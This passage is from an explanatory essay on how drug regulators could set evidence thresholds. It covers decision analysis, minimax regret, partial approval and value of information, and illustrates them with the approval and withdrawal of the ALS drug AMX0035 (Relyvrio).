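where d is the average Z score if the drug works, and r is p × c₂ divided by (1 − p) × c₁. When the two mistakes are equally bad and equally likely, ln(r) is zero and the mark is halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs. A more severe disease raises r and lowers the mark.

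This is the earlier break-even rule in another form. The regulator approves the drug if, after the trial, its chance of working is above c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂), which is 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. For a drug that had a 50% chance of working before the trial, the 9% break-even chance gives the 27.9% threshold.

A larger trial leads to fewer mistakes but takes longer. For pancreatic cancer, the best compromise is 1,027 patients per group, with a passing mark of 0.59 and 98.8% power. The expected harm is about 690 units, where one unit is as bad as one death. A conventional trial with a 2.5% threshold and 90% power would need 1,345 patients per group and have an expected harm of about 1,300 units.

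| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best threshold | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 13% |
| Brain and nervous system cancers | 0.30 | 1,524 | 9.9% | 19% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

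The 2019 version, which Montazerhodjat and Lo published with Leah Isakov, instead gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The calculation can also be used to find the disease that would justify a given threshold. A 2.5% threshold with 90% power would be ideal for a disease that affects about 17,500 people and has a severity of 0.02, which is lower than the severity of any disease on their list.

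### The starting probability

All these results depend on the assumption that, before the trial, a drug has a 50% chance of being effective. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that a 60% chance would raise the threshold for pancreatic cancer to 51.2%. They don't give results for lower chances, but one can calculate them from their formulas.

| Chance that the drug works before the trial | Best threshold for pancreatic cancer | Patients per group |
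|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51.2% | about 690 |
| 50% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| 30% | 11% | about 1,420 |
| 10% | 4% | about 1,670 |
| 5% | 2.6% | about 1,620 |

At 5%, the best threshold for one of the deadliest cancers is almost the same as the conventional one. The case for a much looser standard therefore depends at least as much on how promising the drug is as on how deadly the disease is. Few drugs for deadly cancers have a 50% chance of working when they enter human trials, though some do by phase 3.

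Montazerhodjat and Lo agree that 50% is often the wrong figure. They point out that the FDA sees confidential applications from the whole industry and could form better estimates than anyone else. They argue that ignoring that information could be unethical when patients are dying.

The same formula applies to the man's drug. If it works, it adds 14.8 months of life on average, and if it doesn't, taking it is as bad as losing two months. His trial had about 58 deaths. If the drug had a 10% chance of working before the trial, the best threshold is about 21%. The drug would then pass with an observed hazard ratio as high as 0.81, instead of 0.60, and the trial's power would rise from 27% to 70%.

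If the drug had a 50% chance of working beforehand, it would pass even if patients taking it died at a 20% higher rate than those not taking it. A doctor who saw that result would suspect that the drug was killing people, but the model allows only a fixed benefit or none, so in the model the extra deaths can only be due to chance.

### The size of the benefit

The trials have to be so large because the fixed benefit in the 2015 paper is small, at one eighth of the normal variation between patients. The trial for pancreatic cancer would enrol about 2,050 people, or 9% of all the Americans who had the disease.

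Yet the harm from rejecting an effective drug is set equal to the disease's entire severity score, which is only right if the drug would have removed the whole burden of the disease. Few drugs for fatal diseases come close to that. If an effective drug removed a quarter of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best threshold would fall from 27.9% to about 7%. If it removed a tenth, the threshold would be about 4%.

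The severity score is biased in the other direction for diseases that kill slowly, because it mostly reflects the share of patients who die each year. A disease that kills every patient over several years therefore gets a modest score. The man's disease kills 1,000 people a year while about 2,900 live with it, so its severity is only 0.26 before adding any disability. The score also ignores age, so a child's death counts the same as a 90-year-old's.

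A 2017 version of the analysis for cancer drugs avoids some of these problems. It assumes that an effective drug lengthens survival by 30% and counts only that gain. It also allows for a useless drug shortening life by two months, and starts from a 35% chance that the drug works. The best thresholds were still mostly far above 2.5%. The analysis gave 47.5% for a glioblastoma trial, with 104 patients instead of the 400 actually planned, but 0.9% for one trial in early prostate cancer.

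High thresholds therefore don't require assuming that a drug cures the disease. In the 2017 version, they come partly from the time it takes to recruit patients with rare cancers, many of whom would die before a large trial finished. But the exact thresholds are not robust. The 2015 paper gave 9.9% for brain and nervous system cancers as a group, about a fifth of the later figure for glioblastoma. In the 2017 version, lowering the starting chance from 35% to 20% cut the threshold for advanced brain cancer from 48% to 19%.

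Someone still has to choose the values for harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA set up a board of patients, and perhaps doctors, companies and others, to estimate how bad each type of error is. The board would only advise, which would make it harder for any group to manipulate the result.

### How many approved drugs would work

A looser threshold lets more useless drugs onto the market, but the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. The table compares the conventional threshold with one of 15.4%, which comes from an analysis of an ALS drug discussed below. Both columns assume 80% power.

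| Share of tested drugs that work | Share of passing drugs that work, 2.5% threshold | Share of passing drugs that work, 15.4% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 21% |
| 30% | 93% | 69% |
| 50% | 97% | 84% |

Under the looser threshold, doctors could still trust most approvals if half of the tested drugs work, but if only 5% work, about four out of five approved drugs would be useless.

The main advantage of a looser threshold, which the table leaves out, is that trials need fewer patients. A trial needs about 2.3 times as many patients to reach 80% power at a 2.5% threshold as at 15.4%, and for a rare disease those patients may not exist. A trial with 80% power at the 15.4% threshold has only 46% power at 2.5%.

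Suppose companies run 100 such trials and 30 of the drugs work. If regulators moved the threshold from 2.5% to 15.4%, they would approve about 10 more drugs that work and 9 more that don't, which is a good exchange for a fatal disease. If only 5 of the 100 drugs work, they would approve fewer than 2 more good drugs and about 12 more useless ones. The change would then be justified only if rejecting a good drug were at least seven times as bad as approving a useless one.

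### What companies would submit

These calculations assume a fixed set of drugs in trials, but companies decide what to test partly by the chance of approval. Suppose a trial costs $30 million and approval is worth $400 million to the company. At a 2.5% threshold, a drug that the company believes is useless brings in an expected $10 million, so testing it loses money. At 15.4%, the expected revenue is about $62 million, so testing it is profitable.

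Companies can also run more than one trial of the same drug. If a company ran five independent trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 12% at the usual threshold and 57% at the looser one. A regulator that loosens the threshold therefore needs to know about every trial, including the failures.

The extra applications would lower the share of drugs that work. Suppose a disease has 100 candidate drugs, 30 of which work, and a 15.4% threshold attracts 200 weaker ones, of which 10 work. With 80% power, the share of approved drugs that work would fall from 69% to 44%. The regulator would have chosen its threshold for drugs with a 30% chance of working, but the average chance would now be 13%. The regulator would have to tighten the threshold again, or use a lower starting probability for drugs with little evidence.

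Looser thresholds could also attract good drugs. A company may have a promising treatment for a disease with so few patients that a conventional trial would cost more than the drug could earn. In the example, the 10 extra drugs that work might otherwise never have been tested. It is hard to predict how many companies would respond in each way. One safeguard is a temporary licence that expires unless further data confirm the benefit, so that a useless drug earns money for only a few years.

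### AMX0035 and its first trial

AMX0035 combines two compounds, sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol. Its developer, Amylyx, asked the FDA to approve it for ALS after the CENTAUR trial, in which 137 patients got the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks. The main measure was a scale of physical function on which a healthy person scores 48. According to an FDA briefing document (2022), patients on the drug scored 2.32 points higher at the end than those on the placebo, with a p-value of 0.034.

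This p-value is two-sided, meaning it counts chance results in either direction. The one-sided figure is about 1.7%, so the trial met the usual threshold of below 2.5%. The doubts were about how reliable the result was and whether one such trial was enough.

The FDA objected that the company's analysis did not properly account for patients who died. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited an alternative analysis with a difference of 1.68 points and a p-value of 0.113. It also pointed out that, because of a placebo shortage, the first 18 patients could not be randomised and the next nine all got the placebo. During the trial, 15.7% of the AMX0035 group started other ALS drugs, compared with 4.2% of the placebo group, which could have made AMX0035 look better than it was.

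The trial's other measures gave little support. In slides for the FDA's outside advisers, the agency's reviewers noted no survival benefit at 24 weeks. A marker of nerve damage fell more in the placebo group than in the treated group.

After the 24 weeks, all patients who continued into an extension could take AMX0035. Those who had started on it lived a median of 23.5 months, compared with 18.7 months for those who had started on placebo. But many patients dropped out of the extension, and survival alone had not been a planned measure. In March 2022 the advisers voted 6–4 that the data did not establish that the drug worked.

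Amylyx then submitted new analyses of the same survival data. One compared the treated patients with predictions from a model based on the records of more than 10,000 European patients. The model predicted a median survival of 13.6 months, so the drug appeared to add 9.9 months. However, the placebo group had a similar predicted survival and also outlived it, by about five months. Some of those patients had later taken AMX0035, but the trial's patients may also have been healthier or better cared for than similar patients in the records.

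A second analysis estimated how long the placebo patients would have lived if they had never switched to the drug. It raised the estimated benefit from 4.8 to 9.7 months, but the p-value did not change. The FDA noted that neither analysis added independent evidence and that the second relied on untestable assumptions.

The advisers met again in September. Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, told them that CENTAUR was successful but "not a highly persuasive trial", according to the transcript in the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). Pink Sheet's *Tolerating False Positives* reports that he also argued the agency may need to tolerate more uncertainty for serious diseases. This time the advisers voted 7–2 in favour.

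### Applying the decision analysis to AMX0035

Researchers also used BDA to judge whether the trial's result justified approval. They assumed a 50% chance that the drug worked and a benefit equal to a third of the variation between patients, and calculated that the best p-value threshold was 15.4%. The trial's p-value of about 3% was well below this, so they concluded that the drug's benefits seemed to outweigh its risks. Other assumptions about the size of the benefit gave thresholds from 2.6% to 26.3%.

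The 15.4% threshold depends less on the severity of ALS than it may seem, because the researchers capped the trial's power at 80%. A trial of this size reaches 80% power to detect the assumed benefit when the threshold is 15.4%. Two measures of severity therefore gave the same threshold, even though rejecting a good drug was about 4 times as bad as approving a useless one on the first measure and 17 times as bad on the second. Without the cap, both would have justified an even looser threshold.

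The starting probability that the drug worked mattered much more. The best threshold was reliably above 3% only if that probability was at least 30%. With a starting probability of 5%, which the researchers took as the historical success rate of ALS drugs, the case for approval was no longer clear. They thought 5% was probably too pessimistic for AMX0035, given the earlier evidence on its safety and effects. In the count of past ALS trials described earlier, the success rate was 15% for drugs entering phase 2.

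The next table shows the chance that AMX0035 worked, given the trial's main result and the same assumed benefit. It uses the company's analysis and the less favourable one that Public Citizen cited.

| Chance before the trial | After the trial, company's analysis (p = 0.034) | After the trial, alternative analysis (p = 0.113) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 15% |
| 15% | 62% | 37% |
| 50% | 90% | 77% |

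On the lower of the two severity estimates, rejecting a good drug is 4.4 times as bad as approving a useless one, so approval is the better choice if the drug has more than a 19% chance of working. Someone who initially gave the drug a 15% chance of working should then have favoured approval on either analysis, while someone who initially gave it 5% should have favoured approval only if they trusted the company's analysis.

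But the 4.4 is again based on the assumption that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease. If AMX0035 would have relieved only a quarter of that burden, the break-even chance is 48%. Starting from 15%, approval would then have been justified on the company's analysis but not on the alternative. Side effects were mostly mild stomach and bowel problems, which is a reason to set the break-even chance lower. Reasonable people could have disagreed about this drug in 2022 even if they all used the same method.

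### The kind of approval it received

The FDA approved AMX0035 on 29 September 2022 under the name Relyvrio. In its review, the agency acknowledged more uncertainty than usual about whether the drug worked, but called this acceptable because ALS is fatal and patients had few options. In *A Historic Day in Drug Development* (2022), Sasinowski and Valentine, two lawyers who had advised Amylyx, quote the review and welcome the decision as a model for other rare diseases.

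This was a traditional approval in the United States, although some later accounts, including the review *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, describe it as conditional. FDA's *New Drug Therapy Approvals 2022* (2023) lists Relyvrio among the drugs that got a faster "priority" review, but not among the six new drugs that got accelerated approval that year. The confusion may have arisen because Canada had approved the drug with conditions a few months earlier.

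Accelerated approval would not have suited this case. The FDA explained in its briefing that this route allows a different kind of measure, such as a surrogate endpoint, but not weaker evidence. Physical function and survival matter directly to patients, so strong enough results on either can support traditional approval. The agency was flexible in accepting one imperfect trial with weak supporting evidence.

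Traditional approval also gave the FDA less control if the drug later failed. Amylyx was already running a larger trial, PHOENIX, and had promised at the September meeting to withdraw the drug if that trial failed. Dunn told the advisers that the FDA could also withdraw approval itself. Pink Sheet's *Amylyx’s ALS Pledge Vs. FDA’s Obscure Withdrawal Authority* reports that the agency had rarely used this power and that a hearing could take a long time.

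PHOENIX followed 664 patients for 48 weeks. In March 2024 it found no significant difference between the drug and the placebo on the function scale (p = 0.667), according to the review *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. It also missed its secondary goals, including survival and quality of life. In April the company announced that it would take the drug off the market. Sales formally ended on 31 October 2024, and the FDA withdrew its approval on 29 August 2025, according to FDA's *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application for RELYVRIO* (2025).

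If AMX0035 had the benefit the BDA researchers assumed, a trial of this size would have had about a 99% chance of detecting it. Someone who was 90% sure of that benefit before the trial should have been only about 10% sure after learning that it failed, though a much smaller benefit remains possible.

### Judging the decision by its result

The failure of PHOENIX doesn't by itself show that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug in 2022. If a regulator approves ten drugs that each have a 60% chance of working, about four will fail, even if every approval was reasonable. A regulator that never approved a useless drug for a fatal disease would almost certainly reject many good ones.

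A bad result is still some evidence about the regulator's judgement, but it takes a series of approvals to tell good judgement from bad. Suppose an observer thinks the share of drugs that work, among those the FDA approves on such thin evidence, is equally likely to be 70% or 40%. After one failure, the observer should put the chance that the lower rate is the true one at 67%. After five failures in a row, it would be 97%.

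The FDA cited two earlier ALS drugs as precedents for flexibility. Riluzole missed its goal in two trials under the planned analysis, with p-values of 0.12 and 0.076, and the agency approved it after a different analysis brought both down to 0.05. The agency approved edaravone after one six-month trial in 137 Japanese patients, with a p-value of 0.013. Riluzole is now a standard treatment, while European regulators never approved edaravone. Even counting the later drug, three drugs with such different histories are too few to show whether the FDA has been too lenient.

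Critics can also judge the decision by what officials knew when they made it. The problems with randomisation and the choice of analysis were public before the approval. Before Amylyx applied, the FDA had told the company that a phase 3 trial seemed necessary, and PHOENIX had already enrolled more than half of its patients by the September meeting. These objections would have been just as strong if PHOENIX had succeeded.

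In its published reasons, the FDA called the remaining uncertainty acceptable but didn't estimate the probability that the drug worked. If reviewers thought the drug had a 90% chance of working, its failure should have surprised them and made them question their methods. If they thought it had a 40% chance and approved it because ALS is so severe, failure was more likely than success, and the debate should be about whether 40% was enough.

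## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

The calculations so far need at least a rough probability that the drug works. Sometimes nobody has one that others would accept, perhaps because the drug is the first of its kind or the experts disagree. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but have no credible way to say how likely each one is. They distinguish it from risk, where people know the odds, as they do with a fair die.

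People tend to dislike ambiguity. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) describes experiments in which most people preferred to draw for a prize from an urn with a known chance of winning than from one with an uncertain chance that was just as good on average. Viscusi and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake in a one-off choice, where only the average risk matters. But calculating that average requires a probability for each possible risk, and under ambiguity people can't agree on those probabilities.

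In an example from the economist Charles Manski's *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (2019), patients with a terminal cancer live for one year on average under the status quo. With a new drug, they would live for either a third of a year or five years, so they could lose eight months or gain four years. Their expected survival would be the same with or without the drug if it had a one in seven (14%) chance of working.

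If estimates for this drug varied as much as the base rates for the ALS gene therapy, from 8.3% to 23.8%, its expected effect would range from a loss of about three months to a gain of about five months. Equally defensible priors would then support opposite decisions.

### Worst outcomes and regret

Two well-known rules don't use probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means working out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

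| Choice | Survival if the drug is worse | Survival if the drug is better | Worst survival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| New drug | 4 months | 60 months | 4 months | 8 months |

A regulator following maximin would refuse the drug, and one following minimax regret would approve it.

A regulator can also use regret to judge a trial. If the regulator decides by the trial's result, the regret is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by how much worse off that decision leaves patients. Manski compares a conventional test, which has a 5% chance of approving the drug if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better, with a test that swaps the two rates. The last row of the table adds the best the same trial could do, assuming its result has normally distributed errors.

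| Type I and type II error rates | Regret if the drug is worse (years) | Regret if the drug is better (years) | Largest regret (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 0.05 × 2/3 = 1/30 | 0.20 × 4 = 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 20% and 5% | 0.20 × 2/3 = 2/15 | 0.05 × 4 = 1/5 | 1/5 |
| About 23% and 4% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The regulator can swap the rates without a larger trial by lowering the passing mark for the Z score from 1.64 to 0.84. But the swap helps on average only if the drug has more than a one-in-seven chance of working. If the chance is 5%, the swap raises the expected loss from 0.9 to 1.6 months.

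### How the rules use trial results

Someone who follows maximin may ignore a trial completely. In the cancer example, refusing the drug guarantees an average of one year. Any plan to approve it after a good enough result risks approving a harmful drug by luck, so the worst-case average falls below one year. The plan with the best worst case is therefore never to approve the drug, however well patients do in the trial. The statistician Leonard Savage complained about this in 1951, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that it happens in a broad class of problems.

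Regulators can come close to maximin by using pessimistic figures for both benefit and harm, though few would defend maximin openly. When Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer, her doctors guessed that a bone marrow transplant would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points, with a 4% risk of killing her. She accepted it and recovered. A regulator who lowered the benefit to 6 points and raised the risk to 8% would have refused. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect the FDA of this kind of caution, though they concede that the evidence is thin.

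Minimax regret makes much more use of the data. In a trial with two equal groups, it comes close to choosing the treatment with the better observed average. The largest regret comes from moderate differences between treatments, because choosing the wrong treatment does little harm when the difference is small and rarely happens when it is large. Demanding stronger evidence from the new drug reduces the chance of approving a worse treatment but increases the chance of rejecting a better one, which raises the largest regret.

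Manski and his colleague Aleksey Tetenov calculated the effect for a trial with 145 patients per group and an outcome of success or failure. Choosing the better average had a largest regret of about 1 percentage point in the success rate, compared with 5 points for a conventional test. They also derived a limit for two equal groups:

largest regret ≤ 0.43 × range of possible outcomes ÷ √(patients per group)

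If researchers followed the hundred patients in the man's trial for five years and chose the treatment with the longer average survival over that time, the expected loss from wrong choices would be at most 0.43 × 5 ÷ √50, or about 0.3 years.

Trials planned this way can also be smaller. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) discusses a melanoma trial whose planners accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival. This implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.85 percentage points. He and Tetenov found that 488 patients would have been enough for that, but the trial enrolled 1,939.

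He also criticises the reporting of an early COVID-19 trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who got only standard care. The researchers reported "no benefit" because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski is right that a lack of significance doesn't show a lack of benefit. But much larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so choosing the option with the better average result in the early trial would have meant giving many patients a useless treatment.

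The rule's main weakness is that it would approve about half of all drugs that are exactly as good as the status quo. In the calculation, these mistakes cause patients no loss, provided that the averages already include side effects. But if most new drugs are slightly worse than the status quo, as base rates for some diseases suggest, the small losses from many approvals will add up.

### Approving a drug for some patients

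A regulator doesn't have to make the same choice for everyone. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), Manski proposes giving a new drug to some patients while evidence accumulates. If officials can name the best and worst average outcomes that the drug might have, minimax regret gives the share of patients who should get it:

share on the drug = (best case − status quo) ÷ (best case − worst case)

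For the cancer drug, before any trial, this fraction is (5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1/3), or six patients in seven. If the drug works, the one patient in seven who doesn't get it loses four years. If it doesn't work, the six who get it lose eight months each. Either way, the average loss is 4/7 of a year, or about seven months. The average loss could be as high as eight months if everyone got the drug, or four years if nobody did.

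The share changes as officials learn more. Manski imagines a disease whose patients live an average of 3.5 of the next five years under the status quo. At first nobody knows anything about the new drug, so average survival on it could be anywhere from zero to five years.

| Years since the first patients began | First patients still alive | Possible average survival over five years | Share of new patients on the drug |
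|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 82% | 4.30 | 100% |

After one year, for example, 90% of the first patients are alive. Average survival must be at least 0.9 years, even if the survivors all die immediately, and can't be more than 4.5 years, even if they all live to year five.

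In practice, the FDA would give the company a temporary licence with a limit on sales and adjust the limit as results came in. Phase 3 trials would also run long enough to measure outcomes such as survival instead of surrogate endpoints.

One objection to limiting sales of the drug is that people with the same disease and prospects would get different treatment. Manski answers that they would all have had the same chance of getting the drug, as in a randomised trial or a draft lottery. But people volunteer for trials, and under a sales limit doctors, insurers and prices would determine who got the drug, not a lottery, so wealthier patients might get most of it. Spreading the risk also protects patients only as a group, since each person either gets the drug or doesn't.

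A single limit on total sales would be easiest to enforce, because officials could check it against pharmacy records. Separate limits for different kinds of patients would require tracking who got the drug. Partial approval would also teach doctors little about a very rare disease such as NPC. If 24 American children are born with NPC each year, treating 30% of them would mean treating only about seven.

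Manski's proposal is meant for drugs that nobody can yet classify as beneficial or harmful, so it isn't a strong objection to ask, as the blog Healthcare Economist does, how anyone could justify limiting sales of a beneficial drug or allowing any sales of a harmful one. But the blog may well be right that insurers would refuse to pay until full approval, and that longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop. Manski leaves open how his plan would affect the number of new drugs companies develop.

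### Hidden priors

Bayesians object that refusing to state a prior only hides it. In the cancer example, a regulator who follows maximin acts as if the drug were certain to fail. If the regulator has no trial data and must treat everyone alike, following minimax regret means acting as if the drug had a 50% chance of working, which is much higher than most base rates. Giving the drug to six patients in seven maximises average survival only if its chance of working is exactly one in seven, and at that probability any other share would be just as good.

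Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose a second cancer drug has the opposite effect on the same protein. It would give patients five years if the first drug is harmful, but kill them at once if the first drug works. The largest regret is now 4 years for the status quo, 4.7 for the first drug and 5 for the second. The regulator would switch from the first drug to the status quo because of a drug it wouldn't approve. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that every rule based on regret has this problem unless it amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities.

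In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski replies that such inconsistency matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. He also notes that Bayesians haven't agreed on which prior to use when nobody has a credible one. James Berger, a leading Bayesian, warned that an analysis with an unsuitable prior can be "terrible in a practical sense".

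But regret depends on which outcomes the regulator considers possible, and that choice can be as subjective as a prior. If the cancer drug's best case were 18 months instead of five years, the share of patients who should get it would fall from 86% to 43%. Swapping the test's error rates reduces the largest regret only if the best case is longer than 20 months. A company therefore has a reason to argue for a very long best case, and the rule gives that case full weight however unlikely it is. If the drug had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving patients five years, and 86% of patients got it, patients would still lose about seven months each on average.

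The five-year example has the same problem. After the first year, only 10% of patients on the drug have died, compared with 20% under the status quo, yet the share getting the drug falls slightly because the calculation still allows for the possibility that all the survivors die the next day. If officials assumed that later deaths would be no more common than under the status quo, average survival on the drug would be at least four years, and every new patient should get it after the first year. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* accepts that the list of possibilities is subjective and that decision theory doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Bayesian methods have that limit too.

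### Finding the priors that would reverse a decision

A regulator can use a set of priors instead of choosing a single prior or assuming nothing about the probabilities. Suppose experts agree only that the cancer drug's chance of working is between 5% and 30%. Its expected effect is then between a loss of about five months and a gain of about nine. A regulator who wanted to maximize the worst-case expected effect would refuse the drug. One who wanted to minimize the highest possible expected regret would approve it, because that regret could reach 14 months after a refusal but only 8 after an approval.

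These rules are needed only when different priors in the set lead to different decisions. Officials can check this by calculating which priors would reverse the decision. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest a similar check for hidden bias in a study, which is to calculate how large the bias could be before it is no longer best to fully adopt the treatment that looks better.

For the man's drug, success would add 14.8 months and failure would subtract two, so the break-even chance of success is 12%. A successful hundred-patient trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by about 11. Approval is therefore the better choice for anyone who gave the drug more than about a 1% chance of working before the trial, if they accept the trial and the estimates of benefit and harm.

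AMX0035 was a harder case. The table shows the lowest starting chance that the drug works that would have justified approving it, using the benefit assumed in the decision analysis and the lower of the analysis's two severity estimates.

| Share of the disease's burden that an effective drug would remove | Company's analysis (p = 0.034) | Alternative analysis (p = 0.113) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | 6% |
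| A quarter | 9% | 21% |

Advisers didn't need to settle either dispute to vote for approval if they had thought before the trial that the drug had more than a 21% chance of working, or to vote against it if they had thought the chance was below 2%.

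## Approving now or waiting for more evidence

A regulator can also delay the decision until another trial has finished. Waiting helps only if the result could change the decision, and patients miss any benefit from the treatment in the meantime. Decision analysts weigh the possible gain from waiting against this loss by calculating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning more before making it.

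### What an answer is worth

The woman with 12 months to live can expect a net benefit of 1.8 months from her drug. If she could learn its true effect before deciding, she would take it only in the two cases where it helps. Her expected gain would then be

0.10 × 23 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.3 months

Perfect information is therefore worth 1.5 months to each patient like her. The whole gain comes from avoiding the drug when it is useless or harmful, because without the information she would have taken it.

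A real trial is worth less because it can give the wrong answer. Suppose researchers follow a hundred such patients for two years, half of them on the drug, and the regulator approves it only if the Z score is above 1.96. The trial would almost certainly detect a 24-month benefit, but it would detect a six-month benefit only 44% of the time. The expected gain is about 2.7 months, so the trial is worth 0.9 months per future patient. If the regulator lowered the threshold to 0.84, one useless drug in five would pass, but the chance of detecting the six-month benefit would rise to 83%, and the trial would be worth 1.2 months per future patient.

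If every plausible result would leave the drug worth taking, the trial has no value for this decision, however much scientists might learn from it.

### How long the drug will be in use

Suppose a two-year trial would settle the question, nobody outside the trial could get the drug until it ended, and approving the drug now would end all learning. If the drug is in use for T years from today, approval now gives each year's patients 1.8 months for all T years. Waiting gives them 3.3 months, but only for T − 2 years. The totals are equal when

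break-even time = length of trial × expected gain with the answer ÷ value of the answer

which is 2 × 3.3 ÷ 1.5, or 4.4 years. The regulator should wait if doctors would use the drug for longer than that, and approve it now if a better treatment is likely to replace it sooner.

The break-even time is much longer for a more promising drug. After the successful trial of the man's drug, perfect information would raise its expected gain by only 0.9 months, to about 8.1 months, because the drug will probably work and does little harm if it doesn't. Waiting two years would be better than approving now only if the drug stayed in use for more than 18 years. With the more pessimistic estimates for the woman's drug, immediate approval has an expected benefit of zero, so waiting loses no expected benefit.

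But researchers can keep studying a drug after approval. The table shows the expected gain from the woman's drug if 1,000 people a year develop her disease.

| Policy | Years of life gained if the drug is used for 4 years | Years of life gained if the drug is used for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now and learn nothing more | 600 | 1,500 |
| Wait two years for the trial | 550 | 2,200 |
| Approve now and finish the trial in two years | 850 | 2,500 |
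| Approve now and finish the trial in six years | 600 | 2,000 |

Approving the drug while the trial continues is better than either alternative, provided that approval doesn't slow the trial too much. If a bad drug would stay on the market for more than 4.4 years, the same limit as before, waiting is better.

A trial begun after approval might also never finish. If the chance of that were 20% and the trial otherwise took three years, then over ten years, approving now would be no better than waiting.

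These figures leave out patients who survive the wait and start the drug late, which makes waiting look slightly worse than it is. They also depend on people being able to stop a treatment once they learn it doesn't work. Patients can't stop AMT-130 after surgeons deliver it into the brain, so someone with slowly advancing Huntington's disease has more reason to wait for the confirmatory trial than someone who would lose important abilities before the trial ended.

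### Keeping a trial going after approval

Recruiting for a trial gets harder once the drug is on sale, and patients already on the placebo may leave. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* identifies this as a particular problem for rare diseases other than cancer. The most direct remedy is to recruit patients before approval. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that cancer drugs took an average of three years to go from accelerated to full approval when the confirmatory trial was already under way, and 4.9 years when it started later. The 4.4-year limit for a drug like the woman's falls between those averages. Some of the gap may exist because companies start trials early for the drugs they trust most.

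Sponsors can also run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who can't yet get the drug by prescription. This makes recruitment easier, but the result may not apply to the people already taking the drug.

A company that is already selling a drug under early approval may have little reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. Suppose the drug earns $100 million a year and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the trial will fail. Finishing three years late would bring in an extra $150 million on average, because a drug that doesn't work would stay on sale for three more years. If the drug does work, finishing on time gains the company little, since it is already selling the drug. The expected gain from delay is therefore larger when the company thinks the trial is more likely to fail.

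Some evidence fits this account. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials took a median of 2.3 years when they showed a large benefit and 3.9 years when they didn't. But large benefits take fewer patients and less time to detect, so the difference doesn't prove that companies were stalling.

A small company may need approval in order to fund the confirmatory trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, an inherited heart and muscle disease that fewer than 150 living Americans have. Its developer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, would receive a voucher for faster FDA review on approval, and planned to sell it to fund the trial. A strict rule requiring the trial before approval would have conflicted with this plan. The FDA granted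 accelerated approval in September 2025, based on improved knee strength, and the company had until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients.

Safety studies can stall too. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its experts, and required a further safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that four years later the company had enrolled 21. The study was supposed to measure liver damage, among other harms, and the FDA has since identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused.

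Drugs for rare diseases depend more than other drugs on evidence that arrives after approval. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* (Koong, Irvin and colleagues, 2025) compared 185 orphan drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 with 183 other drugs. Accelerated approval was given to 29% of the orphan drugs and 7% of the others. Studies of the orphan drugs had a median of 65 participants, compared with 150 for the other drugs, and a smaller share of them had finished before approval.

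### How often accelerated approvals are confirmed

Most drugs with accelerated approval go on to get full approval. Ronnebaum, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, counted all accelerated approvals except those for vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. Friends of Cancer Research used a broader set of 344 approvals. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 uses of cancer drugs.

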